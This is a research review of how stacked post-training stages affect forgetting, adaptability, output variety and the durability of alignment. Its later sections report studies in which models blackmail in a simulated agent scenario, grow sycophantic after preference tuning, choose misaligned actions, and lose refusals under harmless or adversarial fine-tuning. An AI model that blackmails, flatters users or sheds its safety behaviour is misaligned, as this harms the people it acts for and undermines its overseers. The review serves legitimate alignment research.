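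Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, mainly of cultural and factual knowledge, along with clear gains in mathematics. Training base models for reasoning caused about as much forgetting and brought larger gains. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* calls the forgetting in both cases minimal. Larger models generally forgot less.

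Results for models that had already been instruction-tuned are more relevant to added stages. Training them on small reasoning datasets caused little forgetting and brought few gains. Among those trained on larger datasets, the OpenThinker models, which used a broad mixture, forgot a low to moderate amount and gained in other areas, while the OpenCodeReasoner models, which used narrower data, forgot a lot and gained little. Some of this forgetting may only be a change in answer format. For example, when the answer options included numbers, an OpenCodeReasoner model would give the number instead of the required letter.

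Harmon and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of sequential fine-tuning often reported severe forgetting, while the models that developers released had forgotten far less. Researchers often train on a single subject in each stage, but developers tend to mix subjects and add general data. In Yichen Liu's main sequence, every stage after the first covers a single subject, so the results may exaggerate what happens in a well-run pipeline.

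Harmon and colleagues didn't train the models any further, so these results don't show how well the models would learn something else. The results do make it less likely that every added stage damages a model, since several kinds of training left most earlier knowledge intact. The researchers also found that averaging a model's weights with those of its earlier checkpoint didn't reliably undo forgetting. Averaging worked for Runze Liu's overtrained checkpoint, but the aim there was to prepare the model for reinforcement learning.

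### The controlled experiment still missing

Existing public checkpoints would allow a better test than any of these. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists models whose developers released a checkpoint after each post-training stage, and the order of the stages varies. Olmo 2 7B went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 8B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Some versions of Olmo 3 7B went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. Repeating Nutter and colleagues' experiment on those versions would show whether the harm comes from SFT in particular or from any substantial post-training.

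Separating the number of stages from their content requires new training runs. A researcher could take four datasets of equal size and train a small model on them in four different orders:

| Sequence | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | General | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
| B | Mathematics | Safety | General | Code |
| C | Code | General | Safety | Mathematics |
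| D | Safety | Code | Mathematics | General |

Each type of data appears once in every position and follows each of the other types exactly once. This makes it possible to distinguish an effect of the data, such as safety training lowering the later-task score most wherever it comes, from an effect of position, such as the fourth stage lowering it most whatever data it uses.

Two more runs would control for the total amount of training. The first would mix all four datasets into a single stage of the same total length. If the later-task score were lower after four separate stages than after this mixed stage, splitting the training into stages would itself reduce adaptability. The second run would be the usual control, trained on ordinary text for the same number of tokens and with the same learning-rate schedule as the four stages.

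Every checkpoint would then learn the same two new tasks, one by SFT and the other by reinforcement learning. With three random seeds, the four sequences would produce 48 checkpoints, and testing each on both tasks at three learning rates would take about 300 short training runs. A university laboratory could do these runs for a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

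## Preference tuning followed by further training

Developers usually run preference tuning after SFT, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. In comparisons from Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade, this reinforcement learning generally worked at least as well after preference tuning as without it, which suggests that preference tuning did not make the models less adaptable. Preference tuning can make a model's answers less varied, which could hinder later reinforcement learning, but how much variety is lost depends heavily on the earlier SFT.

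### The RLHF and DPO objectives

RLHF first fits a reward model to pairs of answers, so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(reward of B − reward of A))

A lead of one point, for example, means a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then learns to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the checkpoint where preference tuning began. The KL divergence measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. This divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the reference model). *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses almost the same objective for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

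The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form:

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and one of them earns one more point. With β = 1, the better answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. The same objective can therefore leave a model almost unchanged or reduce it to a single style of answer, depending on β and the scale of the rewards.

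In Tülu 3's experiments, models that moved further from the reference usually had lower average scores, which suggests that the penalty protects general abilities. But it does little to preserve variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) argues that this form of KL penalty pushes a model towards one high-probability solution. The formula above doesn't require that, since answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. But if a model uses two methods equally often, the penalty for dropping one is only 0.69β. At the β of 0.05 used for the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, that is 0.035 points, while the reward for a correct answer is 10.

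DPO follows from the same solution. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, explains, the formula can be rearranged so that the model's own probabilities define the reward. *Z* cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, which leaves the loss

−log sigmoid(β × [log(new ÷ reference probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ reference probability of the rejected answer)])

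where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*)). If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket equals 1.39. With β = 0.1, this implies only a 53% preference, so the loss keeps pushing the two apart. Only the difference counts, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely and probability moves to answers that nobody rated.

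Some recent pipelines, including Olmo 3 and Nemotron-Cascade, drop the penalty from their reinforcement learning stages. If those stages preserve earlier abilities, something else must be the reason, such as low learning rates or training on the model's own answers.

### Reinforcement learning from SFT and DPO checkpoints

The Tülu team ran RLVR on school mathematics from both a DPO checkpoint and the SFT checkpoint it was trained from. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. The stronger starting model usually did better on test problems. DPO clearly did not stop the model from learning, but it also gave the model a better starting point.

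RLVR after DPO still raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's scores, from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5 on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve.

Ettinger and colleagues report a similar comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, with 1,000 steps of RLVR from each checkpoint. They give scores averaged over ten tests.

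| Starting checkpoint | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 71.9 | 1.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 |

The DPO checkpoint gained 0.4 points less but finished 2.2 points higher. It ended ahead on eight of the ten tests and at most half a point behind on the other two. With a single run from each checkpoint, the small difference in gain is very weak evidence about plasticity.

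The DPO model also had lower token entropy than the SFT model, but its Pass@k on the AIME competition problems was higher for up to 32 attempts. Low entropy was a warning sign in the experiments with very long SFT. Here, the model had become more certain without losing the ability to find correct solutions, so entropy alone would have been a misleading measure of its readiness for reinforcement learning.

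The benefit came from how DPO used its data. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answers, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a development checkpoint further with SFT on the preferred answers alone, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. They suspect that the preferred answers were worse than the examples the model had already learned from, so imitating them did harm, but the contrast with much weaker answers was still informative. That would also fit the damage in the Shadow-FT experiments, where tuned models imitated a small set of general answers.

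In Olmo 3's experiments, scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs and then stalled or fell, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising at that point. The team therefore tuned the amount of data.

The best checkpoint after DPO was also not always the best starting point for the next stage. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team limited how much longer a preferred answer could be than the rejected one in its chat data. This made the model more concise but lowered its mathematics scores. After reinforcement learning, however, the concise model performed better, and its training was steadier. The team guesses that short answers let the model make better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response. Kang and colleagues found that SFT scores likewise did not always identify the best checkpoint for the next stage.

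Settings left over from an earlier stage can also make a model worse in the next one, and the loss could be mistaken for an effect of the new training method. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. DPO at first left the model worse than the SFT checkpoint. The developers had kept two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across experts, both configured for the higher learning rates of earlier stages. The top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens during DPO with these mechanisms on, but for only 5% with them off, and the model then kept its reasoning ability.

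### RLHF before four more stages

The longest chain with published scores after every stage comes from Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which started from Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After SFT, Nvidia ran RLHF and then four more reinforcement learning stages, for instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair. This is nearly the reverse of the Rufus-Air recipe, which puts RLHF last. The table covers the 8-billion-parameter version that always reasons before it answers.

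| Latest stage | Chat (ArenaHard) | Instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 30.2 |
| RLHF | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 33.3 |
| Instruction following | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 32.4 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Programming | 85.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 33.3 |
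| Software repair | 85.8 | 83.7 | 81.4 | 71.4 | 38.5 |

Every stage improved the skill it targeted. The last one still added 5.2 points in software repair, after SFT and four rounds of reinforcement learning. That would be surprising if each stage had seriously reduced the model's ability to learn. However, the team doesn't report software-repair training from an earlier checkpoint, which might have gained more. For mathematics, skipping the instruction-following stage and training straight after RLHF gave very similar results, which serves as a partial control.

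RLHF raised the programming score by 10.6 points, although Wang and colleagues had removed mathematics and competitive programming from its prompts. They attribute the gain to less verbosity and repetition. Their small and medium SFT models reasoned for so long that 15–20% of their answers to AIME problems were unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. RLHF allowed at most 12,000 tokens per response, and the reward model tended to give unfinished responses low scores. The model learned to finish its answers, which helps on any test with a length limit and gives the next training stage more complete answers to reward.

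The team had first tried the opposite order, with mathematics and programming before RLHF. When the mathematics stage started from an RLHF model instead, initial performance was higher and training took far fewer steps. Part of this advantage may come from RLHF shortening overlong SFT answers. A model that already answered concisely might benefit less, and a reward model that favoured long answers could make them longer. In a separate experiment, RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to lengthen responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

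Earlier abilities mostly survived. The one large exception was a 20.8-point drop from RLHF on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact constraints such as a word limit. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that people would like, even when they broke a constraint. The next stage raised the IFEval score by more than RLHF had lowered it. It also reduced chat quality somewhat, but the final model kept 14.1 of the 18.2 points that RLHF had added on ArenaHard. Order mattered here too, since results were much worse when the team tried instruction-following training before RLHF on a version that could also answer without reasoning.

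Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model keeps producing its old behaviours as long as they earn rewards, whereas SFT trains on old examples only if the developer includes them again. They also chose stages whose rewards mostly agree and kept each stage's prompts separate. Their argument predicts a drop like the one on IFEval when rewards conflict. They didn't run the same sequence with SFT to test the explanation.

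### Instruction tuning and DPO compared

Thede and colleagues compare more directly how much SFT and DPO disturb a model. They trained their seven instruction-tuned models on law or medicine using 60,000 instruction examples, 126,000 preference pairs, or the instructions followed by the pairs. They then compared a wide range of each trained model's abilities and default behaviours with those of the original.

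Instruction tuning caused the larger drift in both fields. To check whether the different datasets were responsible, Thede and colleagues repeated DPO under matched training conditions. The average decline after DPO was 2.71%, close to the original 2.43%, compared with 12.66% after instruction tuning. The gap was also wide in some individual abilities, such as multilingual robustness, which fell by about 9% in the worse DPO cases and by up to 29.4% after instruction tuning.

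DPO after instruction tuning recovered some of the losses from instruction tuning, much as the short refresh repaired earlier damage in Yichen Liu and colleagues' experiment. For the Llama models trained on law, instruction following was 13.5% below its starting level after instruction tuning, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. Their answers covered 14.1% less of the expected content than at the start after instruction tuning, and 4.8% more after DPO.

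A small drift can also mean that a model has learned little. When Thede and colleagues limited instruction tuning by averaging weights or using a smaller LoRA rank, the models drifted less but also improved less on legal tasks. Their comparison of instruction tuning and DPO doesn't control for how much the models learned from each. They also measured what the models kept, but didn't then train each version on something new. The results support DPO as the gentler stage but don't show which version would learn better next.

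### Where output variety is lost

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared how varied the answers were from different checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

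| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed almost six times as much variety from Instruct as from Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this mainly to how much variety SFT had left in each model. Think's SFT data came from only two teacher models and had already made its answers very similar, so DPO had little left to remove. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint and used data from more sources. This second round of SFT restored about 40% of the variety lost in the first.

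The researchers conclude that training data determine where variety disappears. That is plausible, but they compared existing checkpoints whose datasets differ in more than the number of teachers, instead of training models on data from two teachers and from ten with everything else equal. Both branches also ended with about the same variety, so broader SFT data seem to have delayed the loss more than prevented it.

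Some of the lost variety was in incorrect answers. Among correct answers alone, less than 10% of the decline remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their variety but got only 50–61% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

### When lost variety would harm the next stage

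If the next stage is SFT, lost variety may not matter much, because the developer supplies the answers the model trains on. While developing Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues compared instruction SFT with and without a Think SFT stage first. The model with the Think stage averaged 47.8 on ten tests, and the model without it averaged 44.5. The Think stage made a better starting point even though, in the released models, it removed 62% of the base model's variety.

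Reinforcement learning depends more on variety in the model's answers because it can strengthen only answers the model still gives. Losing alternative correct methods is risky if harder problems need them, though losing wrong answers isn't a problem in itself.

The most harmful case is a model that has settled on an answer the developer wants to change. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models had converged on the misconception. Reinforcement learning would also have few compliant answers to reward if a model almost always refused a harmless kind of request. It would then be better to start the correction with SFT or DPO on supplied answers.

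Reduced variety can also be temporary. In Nemotron-Cascade, the instruction-following stage lowered entropy, and the mathematics and programming stages, which sampled answers at a higher temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common), brought it back to normal. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers, so their figures are an imperfect guide to reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Two identical answers may follow from quite different reasoning, and that reasoning is much of what the next stage would train.

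### Safety and refusal training

Researchers have tested general preference tuning more thoroughly than safety tuning as a starting point for further training. Safety data are usually mixed with other data. In Olmo 3 Instruct's preference data, for example, about 10% of the prompts come from three safety datasets, so comparing checkpoints from before and after DPO can't isolate the effect of safety training. Nemotron-Cascade's scores for each stage include no dedicated safety test. Yichen Liu and colleagues did train for safety in a separate stage, but they used SFT rather than preference tuning.

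General preference tuning can also unintentionally change safety-related behaviour. In Thede and colleagues' legal experiments, DPO made models somewhat less likely to refuse unsafe requests, by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. Instruction tuning made Llama and Gemma models much more likely to refuse requests that lacked information. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after DPO and persisted through RLVR. Preference pairs contrasting a large model with a small one led to more sycophancy than pairs chosen by a GPT judge. The persistence doesn't prove that the behaviour had become hard to change, because a later stage is unlikely to remove a fault that its rewards don't penalise.

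Refusal training might affect later learning differently from general preference tuning, because it teaches one kind of response to many different requests. A researcher could test this by training two DPO checkpoints on equal amounts of data, with the safety pairs replaced by ordinary ones for one checkpoint, and then running the same reinforcement learning from both.

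## What later training does to earlier alignment

The behaviour that alignment stages teach often doesn't survive later training. Models tend to refuse fewer harmful requests after further training, even when the new data are harmless. The best-known explanation is elasticity, a tendency to return to what the model learned in pretraining. This fragility is evidence against the idea that alignment training makes a model's behaviour hard to change. But it doesn't prove that the model still learns new skills well, since a model that forgets quickly could also learn slowly.

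### The elasticity theorem

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives elasticity by treating training as data compression. A model that gives a token probability *p* can store it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/16 takes four. Lowering the next-token loss is therefore the same as compressing the training text into fewer bits. When one model has to compress several datasets, the largest contributes most to the total bit count, so the best compromise fits that one most closely.

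The theorem concerns a large dataset (such as the pretraining text), a small one (the alignment data) and a still smaller amount of new data. Adding the new data changes how well the model fits the other two, and the change is inversely proportional to each dataset's size:

dataset size × change in the model's divergence from that dataset ≈ constant

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. The same pull stretches the stiffer spring less.

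If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, further training that moves the model 0.00001 away from the pretraining data would move it about 0.1 away from the alignment data. However, the theorem gives this ratio only up to a constant factor. In the proof, the ratio is 10,000 ÷ α², where α describes the shape of an assumed probability distribution, so an α of 10 would reduce it to 100. Real datasets can also be closer in size. Olmo 3, for example, trained on about 136 times as many tokens before post-training as during it.

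The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent, that every token is a 0 or a 1, and that larger models can capture longer stretches of text perfectly. It also assumes that the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, with many small values and a few large ones, and that its shape is the same in every dataset. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption their main theoretical limitation.

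A more serious problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets pooled together, so the order of training makes no difference. Fine-tuning, however, comes last and usually leaves out the old data. The direction of the change is also doubtful. The paper measures fit as a constant minus the compressed length, so the increase it derives would mean that the model compresses both datasets better, not worse. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

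### Resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during one pass of SFT. They trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones (forward), and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones (backward). Backward training gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. For Llama2-7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.167 when the third checkpoint trained on the first's answers and 0.235 in the forward direction. Some gaps were tiny, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target answers, so the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply have been easier to predict.

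The rebound experiment is more relevant to added stages. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers. The models with more positive or safe training had better scores before the second round of training, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. If alignment made models rigid, more alignment training should have slowed this decline.

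Larger models and checkpoints with more pretraining fell faster at first. The pretraining result fits the progressive sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found. But the second stage trained the models to do the opposite of the first, so the experiment can't separate a pull towards pretraining from ordinary learning of the new data.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried to separate the two. They derived an equation in which the change in aligned behaviour during SFT is proportional to

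*a* × (1 − *a*) × (driving term + rebound term)

where *a* is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned. The driving term depends on the new data. In the simplest case, the rebound term depends only on the model's current answers:

rebound = −*a* × concentration of aligned answers + (1 − *a*) × concentration of other answers

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 1 if all the answers continue with the same token and 0.1 if they divide evenly among ten. If a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and its other answers divide evenly among ten tokens, the rebound term is −0.89 when the aligned answers all continue with the same token and −0.08 when they also divide evenly among ten. A model that learned to refuse with one fixed phrase should therefore lose its refusals faster than one that learned varied phrases.

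The experiments agreed with this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safety data, ranging from answers that followed a single template to answers in many styles, and then on other data. Among equally safe models, those trained on narrower safety data lost their safety faster. This happened even when the second stage used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, which makes it less likely that the new data alone caused the loss.

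Bad behaviour was just as easy to reverse. A few steps of training on harmless answers removed most of the misalignment the researchers had deliberately trained into the models. Elasticity, if that is the right name, therefore doesn't affect only good behaviour. The evidence is limited to supervised fine-tuning on small amounts of data, and the researchers couldn't measure the two terms directly in models of this size.

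Harmless examples also differ in how much they weaken earlier alignment. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, took models that had already been tuned and fine-tuned them on 3,000 ordinary instruction examples. The share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 12.7% when the examples were selected at random, but only to 5.8% when they were chosen for producing medium-sized gradients. The examples with the largest gradients weakened alignment the most.

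Those examples often required very short answers, unlike the longer ones the model had learned to give, so the damage may come partly from a mismatch in format, much as in the Shadow-FT experiments. Bach and colleagues also found that training on large-gradient examples moved the models' outputs closer to the base model's than training on medium-gradient ones did. But Llama-3.1-8B still ended much closer to its aligned version than to its base version.

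### Constitutional mid-training of a 120-billion-parameter model

If models return to what they learned early, developers might get more lasting results by teaching values earlier. Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Midtraining*, tried this with Nemotron Super, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters. They mid-trained one version on equal parts ordinary text and documents about a constitution, a written statement of the values a model should follow. They mid-trained a control version on ordinary text alone. Both versions then went through SFT and reinforcement learning.

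The main test simulated a scenario in which the model, acting as an agent, had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Nutter and colleagues later ran the test on the released checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Constitutional mid-training | Control | Difference | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 0% | 19% | 19 points | Cho and colleagues |
| After SFT | 31.5% | 37% | 5.5 points | Nutter and colleagues |
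| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% | 12.5 points | Nutter and colleagues |

Most of the benefit seems to have disappeared during SFT, but the first row comes from a different team. The control's rate also nearly doubled between the first two rows, possibly because the teams ran the test differently or because SFT made both models more likely to carry out a plan. Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between the first row and the others.

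With 400 samples per model, chance could plausibly explain the gap after SFT but is unlikely to explain the gap after reinforcement learning, so some of the benefit probably lasted through both stages. Reinforcement learning did little further harm to the constitutionally trained model, raising its rate by one point, compared with eight for the control.

Nutter and colleagues then took the difference in weights between the two versions before SFT and grafted it onto the control after each later stage. The grafted model blackmailed in 1.2% of samples after SFT and 0.2% after reinforcement learning. The model could therefore still take on the constitutional lesson after post-training, and SFT had probably overwritten much of that lesson in the model that learned it first. The graft also made the model's preferences less decisive after SFT (54 against 62 for the control), and nobody has tested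 whether its good behaviour would persist through another stage.

### The timing of safety data

*Alignment Pretraining* found a more lasting effect in models with 6.9 billion parameters. About 1% of one base model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well. When given two possible actions, this model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the control. After both models went through the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%. Most of the benefit came from documents in the last 10% of base-model training, so early exposure was not essential.

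The answer may depend on which part of alignment has to last. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents, each applying a constitution to the document's subject. They trained one version of the 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only at the end. After identical SFT, the version trained on them throughout chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often. The version trained on them only at the end resisted attempts to get harmful answers at least as well.

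The researchers then trained all the models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. The models' values worsened, but those trained on the reflections from the start still did better than the others. Refusals weakened in every version, and the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the chemistry data included 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate returned to about 2% for every version. Early training on the reflections therefore helped preserve the models' values but didn't clearly protect their refusals.

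Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Similar Models Learn Differently* that recent exposure to safety text can reduce the loss of refusals during later training. They made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint from early in pretraining, trained each on a different kind of text for 500 million tokens, and then gave all six the same SFT. After SFT, the copies trained on safety text and web text scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The same DPO training then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 24.0 points in the safety copy and 32.2 points in the web copy.

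As in the experiments with very long SFT, models with similar scores responded differently to the next stage. Lu and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same safety and web text in opposite orders, and the protection appeared only when the safety text came last. This effect of order also exposes the gap in the elasticity theorem.

The effect also depended on the size of the last stage. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the model's earlier training, and the effect nearly vanished when the final text made up only a few hundredths of a percent. Olmo 3's main mid-training stage used 1.7% as many tokens as its pretraining, so mid-training could be long enough to have an effect, though safety text would normally be only a small part of it.

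Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, instead varied whether they began adding safety data to a 1.7-billion-parameter model at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. After instruction tuning and a round of harmless mathematics training, the model that started at 20% was safest with ordinary sampling, while the one that started at the beginning was safest with a decoding method that discards answers likely to lead to harmful text. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data, but more data didn't always make them safer.

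These findings are consistent with Lu and colleagues' result. Sam and colleagues changed when the safety data began, but in all three versions the data continued to the end of pretraining, so every version had recent exposure to it.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested both harmless fine-tuning and adversarial fine-tuning, which is meant to undo safety. Models that had learned to reflect on safety only during post-training kept doing so after harmless fine-tuning but soon stopped under adversarial fine-tuning. The behaviour lasted better in models that had learned it during both pretraining and post-training. Those models had also received more training in it, so the comparison doesn't show that timing alone made the difference.

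### Persistence and correctability

Developers want good behaviour to persist through later training, but they also want to be able to correct mistakes. A change in how easily training alters a model's behaviour overall would make one of these goals easier to achieve and the other harder.

| | Good behaviour from alignment | Fault from alignment | Fault from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid model | Persists | Hard to correct | Hard to correct |
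| Elastic model | Erodes | Easy to correct | Tends to return after correction |

A rigid model would be safest if its developer had made no mistakes. An elastic model is easier to repair after a bad alignment stage, but the next stage can undo each repair because the repair is also a small amount of training. Faults from pretraining are the most worrying in an elastic model because pretraining uses the most data.

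The experiments don't completely fit either row. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a base model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the control. After post-training, it chose them less often than the control did. Post-training can therefore easily correct a fault from pretraining, perhaps because there are more instances to correct when the model shows the fault often.

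A correction can also be less complete than it looks. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until they scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back. Faded good behaviour may be quick to restore, but a model that seems to have recovered from misalignment may also relapse quickly. Ji and colleagues' account doesn't explain this, because it doesn't distinguish between models that score the same.

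Values taught early can also persist when later training omits them. Minder and colleagues removed every SFT example that cited a particular article of their constitution. Models that had learned the constitution throughout pretraining still cited the missing articles, on average 21% as often as they did after full SFT. This persistence is useful if the article is right, but if it is a mistake, leaving it out of post-training won't be enough to remove it. The researchers didn't test how hard it would be to correct an article by training against it.

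One study concludes that post-training can't install values a model didn't learn in pretraining. Raising the share of safety examples in supervised fine-tuning from 0% to 60% left the models' values almost unchanged. But the study tested only models with at most 3 billion parameters, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so its results don't support such a broad conclusion. If the conclusion held for larger models, developers would have to repeat pretraining to correct some mistakes.

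However, alignment can persist without impairing later learning. Lu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to teach their web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task equally well, but the safety copy lost far fewer of its refusals.

That experiment covers only accidental change, since the arithmetic training wasn't meant to alter refusals. Correctability depends on how the same model responds when a developer tries to change its refusals, for example because it refuses harmless medical questions. A fuller test would train both copies on a small set of corrected answers and count the steps each needs to learn them. If the safety copy needed no more steps than the web copy, its refusals would be durable and correctable.

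## Choices for developers who keep adding stages

A developer may want to add a new alignment requirement, such as a rule about medical advice, to a model that has already been tuned several times. Training the latest checkpoint further takes the least compute. Going back to an earlier checkpoint avoids any harm from the later stages, but the developer then has to repeat those stages.

Restarting from the base model for every release takes more training than adding each update on top of the last, and the difference grows quickly. If a developer makes six updates of equal size and each takes one unit of training, adding each one on top of the last takes 6 units in total. Restarting for every release and repeating all the earlier updates takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 units. For *n* updates, the totals are *n* and *n*(*n* + 1) ÷ 2, so twelve updates would take 12 or 78 units. Developers can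 also combine the two approaches. Adding the first five updates on top of one another and restarting only for the sixth takes 5 + 6 = 11 units.

### Continuing or restarting with all the data

A developer can restart by training the base model, or an early SFT checkpoint, on the old and new data combined. This prevents later stages from overwriting earlier ones and lets the developer leave out data that caused a fault. But the developer must still have the old data and reward programs, and different goals can interfere with one another in a single run.

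*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared continuing to add stages with several alternatives. The researchers started from one SFT checkpoint of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used reinforcement learning to train three specialists, for mathematics, instruction following and software repair. They then tried different ways of combining the three skills in one model. The table gives the share of each specialist's improvement that the combined model achieved, calculated from the paper's scores.

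| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software repair | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reinforcement learning stage after another | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three at once | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| SFT on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight updates | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
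| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Training on everything at once, as a restart does, beat training in sequence by 10 points. Forgetting caused part of the difference, because the mathematics score fell during the software stage, which came after the mathematics training.

Software repair came last in the sequence, so forgetting can't explain the model's lower score there. It solved 47.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the specialist trained from the SFT checkpoint with the same settings solved 51.2%. Reduced plasticity could explain the difference, but so could chance, because the difference is only 17 problems out of 500 and the researchers report one result for each method.

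In a later experiment in the same paper, however, Ma and colleagues trained new mathematics and instruction-following specialists from the distilled model. These did slightly better overall than the specialists trained from the SFT checkpoint, so the extra stage had not stopped the model from learning.

The training method also affects how safe it is to add another stage. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model learned a programming task with little loss of its other abilities when it trained on its own attempts, with a version of itself as the teacher. SFT on answers written by the same teacher taught the model less and caused more forgetting.

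### Replaying earlier data

A developer who continues from the latest checkpoint can mix in data from earlier stages. In the chemistry experiment described earlier, adding safety examples equal to 5% of the new data was enough to preserve refusals. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also found that a model retained much of its earlier knowledge when only 10% of the training data was old.

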